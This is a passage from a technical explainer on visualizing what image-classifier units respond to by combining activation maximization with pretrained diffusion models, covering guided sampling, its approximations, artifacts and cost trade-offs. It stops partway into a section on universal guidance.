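# Ways of coupling a pretrained diffusion model to a classifier's objective for visualization

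## Activation maximization, diffusion models and the places where they can be joined

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what an image classifier, or part of one, responds to. An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". It computes these probabilities from many intermediate numbers, the activations of its internal units. Nobody assigns these units a meaning in advance, so to learn what one responds to, a researcher uses a computer to search for an input image that makes its activation as large as possible. The same search works for a class output.

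Activation maximization on its own usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. One remedy is to add a second network that has already learned what realistic images look like. Diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion, can fill this role without further training. Researchers have tried introducing the classifier's objective at several points in the diffusion model, and the choice affects the amount of computation, the stability and the kind of artifacts in the image.

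### Climbing the gradient of a unit

Write x for the image, as one long list of pixel values, and a(x) for the number to raise, the objective. Activation maximization looks for

x* = argmax a(x)

and the usual way to look is gradient ascent. Start from random pixels, compute how a changes with each pixel, and move every pixel a little in the direction that raises a:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

where η is a small step size. This is the same calculus that trains a network, turned around: training holds the images fixed and changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, trace the method to work by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues.

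People also run large photo collections through the classifier and look at the images that score highest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a photograph contains many things at once, so if a unit fires on a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture doesn't show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack the most informative images.

The term a(x) can be either the raw activation of the chosen class or the logarithm of its probability. Raising the raw activation of the "hartebeest" output tends to raise "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what is specific to hartebeests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore favour the log probability, which rises only if the chosen class's output increases relative to the others. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use the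 raw activation, because a probability can also rise when the other outputs fall, even if the chosen unit is barely active. Both points are correct, and the two choices suit slightly different questions about the unit.

Plain gradient ascent goes wrong in the same way whichever number it maximizes. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier confidently labels "bell pepper" but in which no human would recognize anything. If the search starts from a real photograph, it tends to produce an adversarial example, such as a school bus with invisible changes that the network labels "ostrich".

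The reason is partly arithmetic. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shift each one by a tiny amount δ in whichever direction helps, and a(x) rises by roughly δ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Each contribution is negligible, but there are 150,528 of them, and nothing in the formula asks them to form a visible shape. Zhu and Cangelosi add an observation about what these gradients look like: they often have large high-frequency components (fine, rapidly alternating detail), while natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. So the steepest way up leads away from anything a camera would record. This isn't a quirk of old networks, either. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that naive maximization still often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples. (The same gradients cause trouble when they steer a diffusion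 model.)

### How far one gets without a generator

The traditional fix is to maximize a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, such as one on differences between neighbouring pixels. Other fixes blur the image slightly at each step, or randomly shift and rotate it so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. A popular method is to search over the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients describe the strengths and positions of the waves that add up to the image. MACO, a method from 2023, fixes the strengths at values typical of natural images and searches only over the positions.

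These methods are still in regular use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize groups of neurons, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) runs a Fourier-space search with two simple penalties. But the penalties act mainly on local statistics. Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images that have the right glossy green skin and several scattered fragments of pepper, but no whole pepper.

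*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) best shows what a search can do today without a generator. It adjusts the pixels of a new image until the channel responses in a few layers of the classifier have the same distribution as the responses to a set of real reference images, rather than maximizing the activation. The references are random training images of the class or, for an internal unit, the image patches that activate it most. The method sorts the response values of the new image and of the references and penalizes the squared difference between values of equal rank. A pattern that repeats all over the image produces too many high values, so the penalty discourages it. For internal units, the method also weights each response by its relevance to the unit, so that the visualization of an animal's ear, for example, does not include the grass behind the animal.

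ResNet50, a standard classifier, assigned 29% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's. MACO's result is surprising because the method explicitly raises the class score. Görgün and colleagues attribute it to irrelevant features that mislead the classifier. They also classified the images with CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, which identified the correct class for 13% of MACO's images, 67% of VITAL's and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images higher, both for classes and for internal units, and described them more accurately when they hadn't been told the class.

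Some of this is probably built in, since VITAL copies the feature statistics of real images of the class and its results should therefore resemble the class. On one vision transformer (a newer type of classifier), CLIP recognized VITAL's images more often than real photographs, 68% against 65%, which suggests that the score favors prototypical pictures. A method that imitates reference images is also poorly suited to revealing a response to something those images lack. Still, VITAL is a strong method to compare against. It needs no generator, and it takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image and two to three minutes for an internal unit. Its images are not photographically realistic, and Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to paintings by Manet.

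They name diffusion models as a promising way to close that gap, but warn that the generator may add its own artifacts. This concern predates diffusion models. Around 2016, Nguyen and colleagues searched over the input code of an image-generating network instead of the pixels, which greatly improved the images. But their survey cautions that with a strong generator, it becomes unclear whether a visible feature comes from the classifier or the generator. Every method that relies on a diffusion model for realism has the same problem.

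### What a diffusion model computes

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the approach the form that most later work builds on. Take a clean training image x₀, draw an array ε of independent Gaussian random numbers of the same size, and mix the two:

x_t = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ε

The number α sets the noise level. With α near 1 the mixture is almost the clean image, and with α near 0 it is almost pure noise. The index t counts the noise levels, so that α falls as t rises. (The notation is that of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. Ho and colleagues write this α with a bar over it, and some textbooks use the letter for its square root, which is an easy way to get a formula wrong.)

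The denoiser, written ε_θ, is a neural network that receives x_t and t and has to guess ε. Its training loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over images, noise levels and noise. A guess about the noise is also a guess about the image, since one can solve the mixing formula for x₀:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α

The predicted clean image can be computed at any noise level with a single evaluation of the denoiser. It is important for visualization because ordinary classifiers are trained only on clean images.

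A perfect denoiser's estimate x̂₀ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t, because the mean minimizes squared error. If x_t is so noisy that it could hide a dog facing left or right, x̂₀ is a blur of both rather than a typical clean image. As the noise falls, fewer clean images remain plausible and x̂₀ sharpens.

Tweedie's formula makes the link to probability exact. Let p_t be the density of noisy images at level t. Each possible x₀ contributes a Gaussian bump to p_t, centred at √α x₀ with variance 1 − α. Differentiating log p_t therefore gives the average of (√α x₀ − x_t)/(1 − α) over the clean images that could lie behind x_t. Rearranged:

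√α E[x₀ | x_t] = x_t + (1 − α) ∇log p_t(x_t)

So the average clean image lies in the direction in which noisy images become more probable, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the whole denoising operation as a single step of gradient ascent on log p_t. Comparing this with the expression for x̂₀ gives

∇log p_t(x_t) = −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − α)

The denoiser's output, rescaled, is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, so the gradient is available even when the density itself can't be computed. This is the most useful property of diffusion models for keeping a search realistic.

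To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and added a little fresh noise at nearly every one. Song and colleagues found a deterministic alternative, known as DDIM, that works with the same trained denoiser. Writing α′ for the value at the next, less noisy level, one step is

x′ = √α′ x̂₀ + √(1 − α′) ε_θ(x_t, t)

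Each DDIM step estimates the clean image, then mixes a smaller amount of the estimated noise back in. The steps can skip most of the noise levels, and Song and colleagues reported good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with the original sampler. Since DDIM adds no new randomness, the starting noise determines the finished image, and the image is a differentiable function of that noise.

Stable Diffusion, a modern text-to-image system, is a latent diffusion model. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller code, the denoiser works on codes, and a decoder turns the finished code into pixels. A classifier can therefore be applied only after the decoder has run, and its gradient has to pass back through the decoder. The denoiser also takes a conditioning input, usually an encoded text prompt, that specifies what to depict. With DDIM, the image depends only on the starting noise and the conditioning.

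### The distribution worth aiming for

A diffusion model stands for a distribution p(x) over realistic images, the prior. The classifier supplies a(x). Most ways of combining the two aim, more or less openly, at the same target:

q(x) = p(x) exp(λ a(x)) / Z

Here λ sets the weight of the activation, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With λ = 0, the target is the prior. As λ grows, probability shifts toward images that activate the unit, but an image with zero probability under p still has zero probability under the target.

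If a(x) is the log-probability that the classifier gives to a class y, and λ = 1, the target is p(x) p(y|x) up to a constant, which by Bayes' rule is the distribution of realistic images given that class. For an internal unit there is no such reading. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a different justification that covers both cases. Suppose one wants a distribution r whose average activation reaches some required level, and which otherwise departs from the prior as little as possible. Measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(r‖p), the average of log(r/p) under r. With λ as the price of activation, one should minimize KL(r‖p) − λ E_r[a(x)], and substituting the definition of q gives

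KL(r‖p) − λ E_r[a(x)] = KL(r‖q) − log Z

The last term does not depend on r, and a divergence is never negative, so the minimum is at r = q.

The obvious alternative to the soft target is a hard cutoff, which keeps the realistic images whose activation exceeds a threshold and discards the rest. Browsing the top-scoring photographs does roughly the same thing. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on an artificial two-dimensional distribution, matching them to have the same average activation. The soft target was closer to the prior at both the lowest of three activation levels (0.150 versus 0.203) and the highest (0.510 versus 0.620), on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The theory guarantees a result of this kind for the KL divergence, so the test is mainly an illustration.

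A further attraction of the target is that its logarithm splits into a sum, and so does the gradient:

∇log q(x) = ∇log p(x) + λ ∇a(x)

One term makes the image more realistic and the other increases the activation. The denoiser supplies its gradient for noisy images, but an ordinary classifier gives sensible outputs only on clean ones. Methods differ largely in how they handle this mismatch.

Zhou and colleagues concede that the target's prior over natural images, p(x), can also hide unnatural evidence that matters to the model. If a unit responds to a strange texture that no photograph contains, p(x) will suppress that texture.

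### Drawing samples and finding the peak

One can draw samples from a target distribution or look for its peak, the single image with the highest density. In high dimensions, these are quite different tasks.

The procedural difference is small. To find a peak, follow ∇log q uphill. To draw samples, follow the same gradient and add noise of the right size at each step, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics:

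x ← x + η ∇log q(x) + √(2η) z

with z fresh Gaussian noise. Leave out z and the walk settles at a local peak; keep it, and with small steps and enough time the walk visits images in proportion to their probability.

Maximizing a density and sampling from it can produce images that look completely different. Consider independent standard Gaussian noise in each of the 196,608 values of a 256-by-256 colour image. The density is highest at zero, which is a uniform grey picture. But the region around zero has almost no volume, so practically every sample lies about √196,608 ≈ 443 away from it, and none of them looks grey.

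In real diffusion models, too, an image can be more probable than any ordinary sample yet less realistic than all of them. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) presents a sampler that steers toward high-density images. Starting from partly noised images, it produced blank images at high noise, cartoon-like drawings at moderate noise and blurry pictures at low noise, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood, and on a dataset of faces the model's likelihood estimate had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, with simpler images rated more probable. The sampler only approximates the true peak of the density, but the trend toward simpler images is clear enough.

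A peak search conveniently gives one image for the unit, but better optimization does not necessarily make that image more lifelike, even with a perfect prior. Samples look like the things the prior generates, and a set of them can show that a unit responds to several different things, but no single sample is the definitive image for the unit.

Zhou and colleagues argue for sampling, which they tested on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision model, against MACO, which finds a peak in activation, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt. They tuned all three to similar activation levels. Four human raters, who did not know which method had made which images, rated how clearly the images conveyed a shared concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The sampled images scored 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. That's a large gap for a small study, but MACO has no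 learned prior, so most of the gain over it could come from using a diffusion model rather than from sampling instead of finding a peak.

### A case with an exact answer

With real images nobody can compute the target exactly, so it is hard to tell whether a method has hit it. In one dimension one can. Let an "image" be a single number x, let the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the unit have activation

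a(x) = −5(x − 2)²

which is greatest at x = 2 and falls away on both sides. Take λ = 1. Up to constants, the logarithm of the target is

log q(x) = −x²/2 − 5(x − 2)² = −(11/2)x² + 20x = −(11/2)(x − 20/11)²

where each equals sign ignores terms without x. This is again a normal distribution. Its mean is 20/11 ≈ 1.82, its variance is 1/11, and its standard deviation is therefore about 0.30.

Plain activation maximization, which ignores the data, would return 2. The prior moves the answer only slightly toward 0, because the unit's preference is ten times as sharply curved as the data's log-density. The mean and peak of a normal distribution coincide, so a correct peak search returns 1.82 every time, while a correct sampler returns values scattered around 1.82 with a standard deviation of 0.30.

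### Where the classifier's gradient can enter

In all the methods at issue, both networks keep their trained weights. What differs is the thing that the gradient of a changes, and the path it takes to get there:

- Each sampler step: x_t → denoiser → x̂₀ → classifier → a. The gradient of a nudges the intermediate image, and the sampler moves on to the next noise level.
- The sampler's inputs: starting noise and conditioning → all the sampler steps → finished image → classifier → a. The gradient runs back through the whole chain and changes the inputs, and the sampler starts again from the top.
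- A pixel search: x → classifier → a, and separately x plus noise → denoiser → prediction error. The image itself changes, to raise a and to lower the error.

Adjusting the sampler's steps, usually called guidance, needs only one run of the sampler. At every step, Zhou and colleagues compute the activation on the predicted clean image and add its gradient to the update. Early in the run, however, the predicted image that the classifier receives is a blurred average.

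*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) changes the sampler's inputs instead. Because DDIM is deterministic, the method can treat the entire sampler as one differentiable function and adjust the starting noise and the conditioning until the finished image has the desired effect on the classifier. The classifier is therefore applied to a proper image, but each adjustment requires a derivative through every step of the sampler. The intermediate results do not all fit in a graphics card's memory, so the method recomputes many of them as needed.

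A pixel search uses the original form of activation maximization, without a sampler, but replaces the handmade penalty R(x) with one computed from the denoiser. It adds noise to the current image, uses the denoiser to predict that noise, and treats a large error as a sign that the image is unrealistic. This approach belongs to an older family of methods, plug-and-play priors, which use a separately trained denoiser as the realism term of an optimization.

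Another way to get a realistic visualization is to search only for a text prompt, as *DEXTER* (2025) does, but this limits the result to what a prompt can produce. One can also train a new conditional diffusion model, but Augustin and colleagues object that this requires training examples that don't exist for such tasks, and new training for every classifier studied.

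## Guiding each sampling step with the predicted clean image

Guidance began with classifiers built for noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wanted a diffusion model to draw a requested class, such as Pembroke Welsh corgis. They trained a classifier on images carrying every amount of noise that occurs during sampling, so that it could estimate the probability of a class y from the noisy image x_t itself. By Bayes' rule, the sampler should then follow ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log p(y|x_t). The denoiser's output is −√(1 − α) times the first term, so adding the second amounts to an ordinary DDIM step with an edited noise prediction:

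ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s √(1 − α) ∇log p(y|x_t)

Here s is the guidance strength, which is 1 under Bayes' rule. At that strength, the classifier gave the requested classes a probability of around 50% on the finished images, but the images did not look like those classes. At s = 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the corgis looked like corgis. FID, a distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), fell from 33.0 to 12.0. However, the samples became less varied. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real images the samples cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. So even with a classifier made for guidance, a strength that works has to be found by trial and error.

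This recipe rarely suits visualization, because the network to be explained was already trained on clean images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, note that one generally can't plug in a pretrained classifier for this reason. Retraining the network on noisy images would produce a different network with different units, and the pictures would be of those units instead of the original ones. *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a less demanding method that lightly fine-tunes several experts, each for one range of noise levels, but these experts also differ from the network under study.

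Applying the unmodified classifier to x_t doesn't work either. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on clean photographs of faces to tell whether a face was female, then tested it on photographs with increasing noise. Its accuracy fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through the 400 noise levels, but was high again when they gave the network the predicted clean image x̂₀ instead of x_t.

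### One guided step

The way out is to denoise first and classify afterwards. With a(x) as the activation to raise and λ as its weight, one step from x_t goes like this:

1. Run the denoiser on x_t and compute the predicted clean image x̂₀, decoded into pixels if the model is a latent one.
2. Run the classifier on x̂₀ and read off a(x̂₀).
3. Backpropagate from a(x̂₀) through the classifier and then through the denoiser, down to x_t. This gives the gradient g of the activation with respect to the noisy image.
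4. Edit the noise prediction: ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ √(1 − α) g.
5. Take the DDIM step to the next noise level, using ε̂ both to compute the clean image and to mix noise back in.

*GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) omits the factor √(1 − α), which makes its guidance relatively stronger as the noise falls. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes an ordinary DDIM step and then adds a multiple of the gradient to the result. The direction g is the same in each case, so the implementations differ mostly in how the guidance strength changes over the sampling steps. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of guidance to produce their images for internal features, and *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) adds further optimization and repeated noising to it.

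The method needs no training and only one run of the sampler. *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) puts running time and memory use at about twice those of unguided sampling. The increase comes from step 3, because the backward pass needs the denoiser's intermediate results. But it needs them for only one noise level at a time, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

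### What the denoiser's derivative does

Much of that cost goes on pulling the gradient back through the denoiser, and it is tempting to skip this. To see what would be lost, consider how x̂₀ changes when x_t moves a little. With a perfect denoiser, a small shift of x_t in some direction gives more weight, in the average x̂₀, to the clean images that lie further in that direction, and the average moves accordingly. How far it moves, and which other pixels move with it, depends on how the plausible clean images vary together. Differentiating Tweedie's formula makes this exact:

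∂x̂₀/∂x_t = (√α / (1 − α)) Cov[x₀ | x_t]

Cov[x₀ | x_t] is the covariance matrix of the clean images given x_t. By the chain rule, g is this matrix, with its prefactor, times ∇a(x̂₀), the ordinary pixel gradient of activation maximization. Putting g into steps 4 and 5 cancels the prefactors, and the clean image that the sampler ends up using is

x̂₀ + λ Cov[x₀ | x_t] ∇a(x̂₀)

The sampler moves its estimate along the classifier's gradient after the covariance has filtered that gradient. If the gradient points toward a faint speckle across the whole picture, but the plausible clean images don't differ from one another by such speckle, the covariance is close to zero in that direction and removes almost all of the change. A change that matches a real difference between the plausible images, such as whether a dog has pointed or floppy ears, passes through the filter and also spreads to other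 pixels that vary with the ears. The filter allows broad changes early in the run, when the plausible images differ in layout and subject, but only changes in fine detail late in the run.

Skipping the derivative means treating ε_θ as a constant. In the formula for x̂₀, only the term x_t/√α then changes with x_t, so ∂x̂₀/∂x_t is just 1/√α, and the sampler uses

x̂₀ + λ ((1 − α)/α) ∇a(x̂₀)

The factor (1 − α)/α is the variance that each pixel would have, independently of the others, if every array of pixels were equally plausible before x_t was observed. Skipping the derivative therefore filters the gradient as if there were no prior. The speckle enters the image at full size, and the next denoiser pass may or may not remove it. A trained denoiser only approximates the ideal average, so its derivative is also an imperfect filter, but that derivative is the main difference between the guided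 step and gradient ascent on pixels.

### The response to an average image

The guided step also contains an approximation that doesn't go away with a perfect denoiser. Recall the target q(x) = p(x) exp(λ a(x)) / Z. To sample from it, one needs the density of its noisy versions. Adding noise to images drawn from q gives x_t the density

q_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) E[exp(λ a(x₀)) | x_t] / Z

where the average runs over the clean images that could lie behind x_t. Taking logarithms and gradients,

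∇log q_t(x_t) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log E[exp(λ a(x₀)) | x_t]

The last term, the exact guidance, depends on the exponential average of the unit's responses to the images that x_t might still become. The guided step replaces this term with λ ∇a(x̂₀), which is based on the unit's response to a single image, the average of those images.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2022) popularized this substitution. The method restores degraded images, so its objective is agreement with a measurement such as a blurred photograph. The substitution distorts the objective less there than in visualization, because blurring is linear and blurring the average image gives the average of the blurred images. A classifier is nonlinear, so its response to a mixture of a cat and a lorry may be far from its average response to cats and lorries.

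*Imaginative Generative AI* (2026) calls the substitution a heuristic without a general error bound, but the error can be bounded under some assumptions. In *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) assume that the gradient of the objective changes at a rate of at most L. The objective's value at the average clean image then differs from its average value over all plausible clean images by at most L/2 times the total variance of those images. The gap can therefore be largest when noise is high or the objective is sharply curved, but nobody knows a useful value of L for a deep classifier.

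The one-dimensional example, with standard normal data, a(x) = −5(x − 2)² and λ = 1, gives actual numbers. Given a noisy value x_t, the possible clean values have mean x̂₀ = √α x_t and variance 1 − α. The function exp(a) is a bump around 2 with variance 0.1. Averaging it over the possible clean values widens the bump to variance 0.1 + 1 − α, so the two gradients are

exact: √α (2 − x̂₀) / (0.1 + 1 − α)

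approximate: √α (2 − x̂₀) / 0.1

The approximate guidance vector points the same way as the exact one but is (0.1 + 1 − α)/0.1 times as long. This ratio is 10 at α = 0.1 and 2 at α = 0.9, and it reaches 1 only at the very end of sampling, when α = 1. Raising the strength λ makes the mismatch worse because it narrows the bump. For general λ the ratio is 1 + 10λ(1 − α), which is 91 for λ = 10 at α = 0.1.

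What does the sampler then return? With very many small DDIM steps, the approximate guidance moves the value according to

dx/dα = 10/√α − 5x

from α = 0 to α = 1, and this equation has an explicit solution. The influence of the starting noise shrinks by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, so the results have a mean of 2.31 and a standard deviation of only 0.007. The right answer was 1.82 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Nearly all the variety has gone, and the result has even overshot 2, the value the unit likes best. The overshoot comes from the early steps. At high noise the denoiser shrinks its estimate toward the mean of the data, so guidance has to push x_t far beyond 2 to bring x̂₀ near 2, and part of the excess is still there when the shrinking stops. A procedure meant to draw samples has become an optimizer, and a slightly inaccurate one.

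Gleich and Schmidler (2026) describe the same tendency in general terms in *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They say that the point estimate ignores uncertainty about the clean image and pushes the sampler too strongly toward the peak.

### Choosing the strength over time

In the example, multiplying the approximate gradient by 0.1/(0.1 + 1 − α) makes the sampler exact. This factor is 1/10 at α = 0.1 and 1/2 at α = 0.9. No such formula exists for a real unit, because its activation curves differently in every direction and at every image. But wherever the activation has a peak, a constant λ is likely to be too strong at the start, so λ should increase as the noise falls.

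Shen and colleagues observe that an earlier method already followed much the same rule in practice, setting most of its guidance weights proportional to √α. To explain this, they treat guidance as optimization and prove that a gradient step of suitable size, which is proportional to √α, lowers the loss by at least a certain fraction. But that fraction depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance Cov[x₀ | x_t], which is probably close to zero because realistic images hardly vary in some directions. The theorem therefore probably guarantees little, and the practical experience behind the weights is better evidence for the rule. Vaeth and colleagues go further and let the guidance start near zero, because an almost pure-noise image gives unreliable gradients that could spoil the whole run.

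The guidance strength also depends on the scale of the objective. Image restoration has a known measurement to match, and Chung and colleagues normalize the step size by the remaining mismatch. An activation has no target value, so that rule doesn't transfer directly. Ren and colleagues instead fix the length of the guidance vector. The sampler they use adds noise of standard deviation σ at each step, and in an image with n values that noise has a length close to σ√n. They rescale the gradient to a fraction of this length, so units with large activations don't get stronger guidance than units with small ones.

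Weak guidance in the early steps is a problem because the sampler settles the picture's composition then. A unit that has no influence during those steps can only alter details later.

### Artifacts

Most typical faults of guided images come from the blurred early estimates. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) notes that one-step predictions vary less than real data. In the one-dimensional example, x̂₀ has variance α, so at α = 0.1 its variance is a tenth of that of the real data. For images, this means soft, greyish pictures that resemble one another. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's one-step estimates with the finished picture for the prompt "A kangaroo in a field" and found the estimates inaccurate at high noise. The classifier's gradient is then a direction for improving a picture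 that the sampler won't produce.

The average can be misleading as well as vague. Gleich and Schmidler illustrate this with a distribution of eight clusters arranged in a ring. At high noise, all eight are still possible, and x̂₀ lies in the empty centre. At moderate noise, two are still possible, and in their example x̂₀ lies near the wrong one. If the clusters were object classes, the classifier would be scoring an object that doesn't exist in the first case and one that might not appear in the final image in the second.

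Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" and plotted the classifier's loss during the runs. The loss oscillated while the noise was high and then dropped quickly, which is consistent with the guidance taking effect late, after the sampler has fixed the layout. One plot also shows a run that reached a low loss without producing the bird, which they attribute to adversarial gradients. A high activation on the finished image therefore doesn't prove that the image shows what the unit responds to.

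A late influence matters most when the prior rarely generates what the unit responds to. Wallace and colleagues used classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models to guide Stable Diffusion toward classes it had learned poorly. Compared with no guidance, one-step guidance worsened the per-class FID against real images by 6.1% for birds, 0.27% for dogs and 13.7% for aircraft, while their own method, which adjusts the starting noise, improved it in all three cases. They controlled the baseline's tuning, which may have favored their method, but doing worse than no guidance still points to a real problem with rare content.

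*GUIDE* contains a more extreme case. Cywiński and colleagues trained a diffusion model on only two classes, goldfish and tiger sharks, and guided it with a classifier trained on all the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One guidance term steered the image toward one of the two fish, and another steered it toward a class the diffusion model had never learned. The resulting images all showed goldfish or sharks, but with features of the other class, such as the oblong shape of a baguette, hay, or a snowy background. Because one of the two terms favored a fish, the experiment can't show what the unfamiliar class would have produced alone. It does illustrate how a diffusion model can express a classifier's objective as changes to the subjects it was trained on. A researcher who looked at such pictures without knowing the objective might conclude that the classifier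 unit detects fish.

At high guidance strength, the main problem shifts from content to image quality. A strong push adds structure that is neither image nor random noise, so x_t no longer resembles the denoiser's training data at that noise level, and the next estimate gets worse. *EnJoi* (2026), a method for combining a learned model of a physical system with measurements, attributes this kind of drift to both the x̂₀ approximation and the finite size of the sampler's steps, and notes that a large guidance signal makes it worse. To correct it, the method pauses at a noise level and runs some Langevin steps there until x_t looks normal again. Each of these steps requires another denoiser pass. Ren and colleagues likewise find that more guidance brings the output closer to the condition but worsens FID, and they recommend always reporting both. For visualization, an activation score alone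 is therefore a poor way to choose λ.

### Using more than one clean image

If the trouble is that one blurred average stands in for many sharp images, the natural correction is to look at several images. *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (2023) does so in the cheapest way. It draws n images from a normal distribution around x̂₀ with an adjustable standard deviation r, and uses the gradient of

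log (1/n) Σ exp(λ a(x̂₀ + r z_i))

with each z_i a fresh array of random noise. One denoiser pass serves all n images, and only the classifier runs n times. In the one-dimensional example this is exactly right, given enough samples, because the possible clean values do follow a normal distribution, and r² = 1 − α gives the correct spread.

Images, however, are high-dimensional, and Shen and colleagues point out that in high dimensions, independent noise of standard deviation r puts practically every sample at the same distance from x̂₀. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance is about 388 r. The samples are all the same blurred picture with different noise added, while the real candidates are sharp pictures that differ in content, and the two sets probably don't overlap at all. The added noise also means that the classifier again receives noisy inputs, which using x̂₀ was supposed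 to avoid.

DiME, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), gives the classifier a sharp image. From each x_t, it runs the sampler without guidance until it produces a clean image, then applies the classifier to that image. DiME is meant to find a small, meaningful change to a photograph that flips the classifier's decision, so it starts from the photograph with noise added up to level 60 of 200, rather than from pure noise. An inner run from level t takes t denoiser passes, so one explanation takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes, close to the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report. By the same count, a visualization that started from pure noise at level 200 would take 20,100 passes.

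Backpropagating through such a long inner run would take too much memory, so DiME uses the shortcut described above and multiplies the classifier's gradient by 1/√α. This loses the filtering by the covariance. The damage is limited because the run starts from a moderately noisy photograph, so α never gets close to 0, and an extra loss keeps the result similar to the original. Each inner run also produces only one of the possible clean images, which makes the gradient partly random. Jeanneret and colleagues rely on the errors averaging out over the steps.

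In a comparison of variants on photographs of faces, DiME flipped the classifier's decision for 97.9% of the images. A variant that gave the same classifier the noisy image directly flipped only 19.7%, not far above the 8.6% for a sampler with no guidance. Using the gradient from the original photograph at every step flipped 70.0%, but the results were much less realistic (an FID of 98.9, against 50.2 for DiME). The experiment strongly supports giving the classifier clean images, but it doesn't include guidance with the one-step estimate x̂₀, so it doesn't show whether the inner runs are worth the extra computation. *MaskDiME* (2026) extends this work with masks, derived from the classifier's gradients, that confine the changes to the relevant parts of the photograph.

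Two corrections from 2026 lie between these extremes. Ren and colleagues draw several versions of the next, slightly less noisy image, denoise each in one pass, and average the objective over the resulting estimates. These estimates are sharper than x̂₀ and can differ in content, but each sample requires one more denoiser pass. Under their assumptions, this gives a smaller error bound for the average of the objective, and they report better results in handwriting generation, image restoration and molecule design.

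This corrects the wrong average for drawing samples from q, though. The exact term averages exp(λ a), while this method averages the loss, which here would be −λ a. In the one-dimensional example, the average of −5(x₀ − 2)² over clean values with mean x̂₀ and variance v is −5(x̂₀ − 2)² − 5v. Because v doesn't depend on x_t, the gradient is the same as before, still ten times too large at α = 0.1. Any benefit for a real unit has to come from the better images that the classifier receives.

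Gleich and Schmidler estimate the right average. They run several samplers side by side, and at selected noise levels they finish a number of images from each one and average the classifier's probability for the requested class. Then they duplicate the samplers with high averages and drop the others. To save time, most of the finishing runs use a few coarse steps, and a smaller number of finer runs correct the coarse estimate. Selection needs no gradient, so the method does not backpropagate through these runs. For an internal unit, exp(λ a) could replace the class probability.

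On six ImageNet classes, a tuned form of ordinary guidance produced the requested class in 20.2% of runs. The corrected version, with four samplers and one round of selection, did so in 58.3%. But a corrected run takes several times as long, so Gleich and Schmidler also repeated ordinary guidance for the same amount of time and counted a success if any attempt produced the class. Ordinary guidance then succeeded slightly more often, at 67.7% against 61.3%. The corrected version still did better on the two classes that ordinary guidance produced least often, by one percentage point for hamsters and 13 for tandem bicycles. For a unit that responds to something common, it is therefore better to spend the time on several runs of ordinary guidance.

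## Universal guidance: inner optimization and repeated noising

Universal guidance, Bansal and colleagues' algorithm, keeps the guided step and adds two loops. One moves the predicted clean image further toward the objective, and the other runs the denoiser more times so that it can repair damage from strong guidance.

### The algorithm

At every noise level, the sampler goes through these steps k times:

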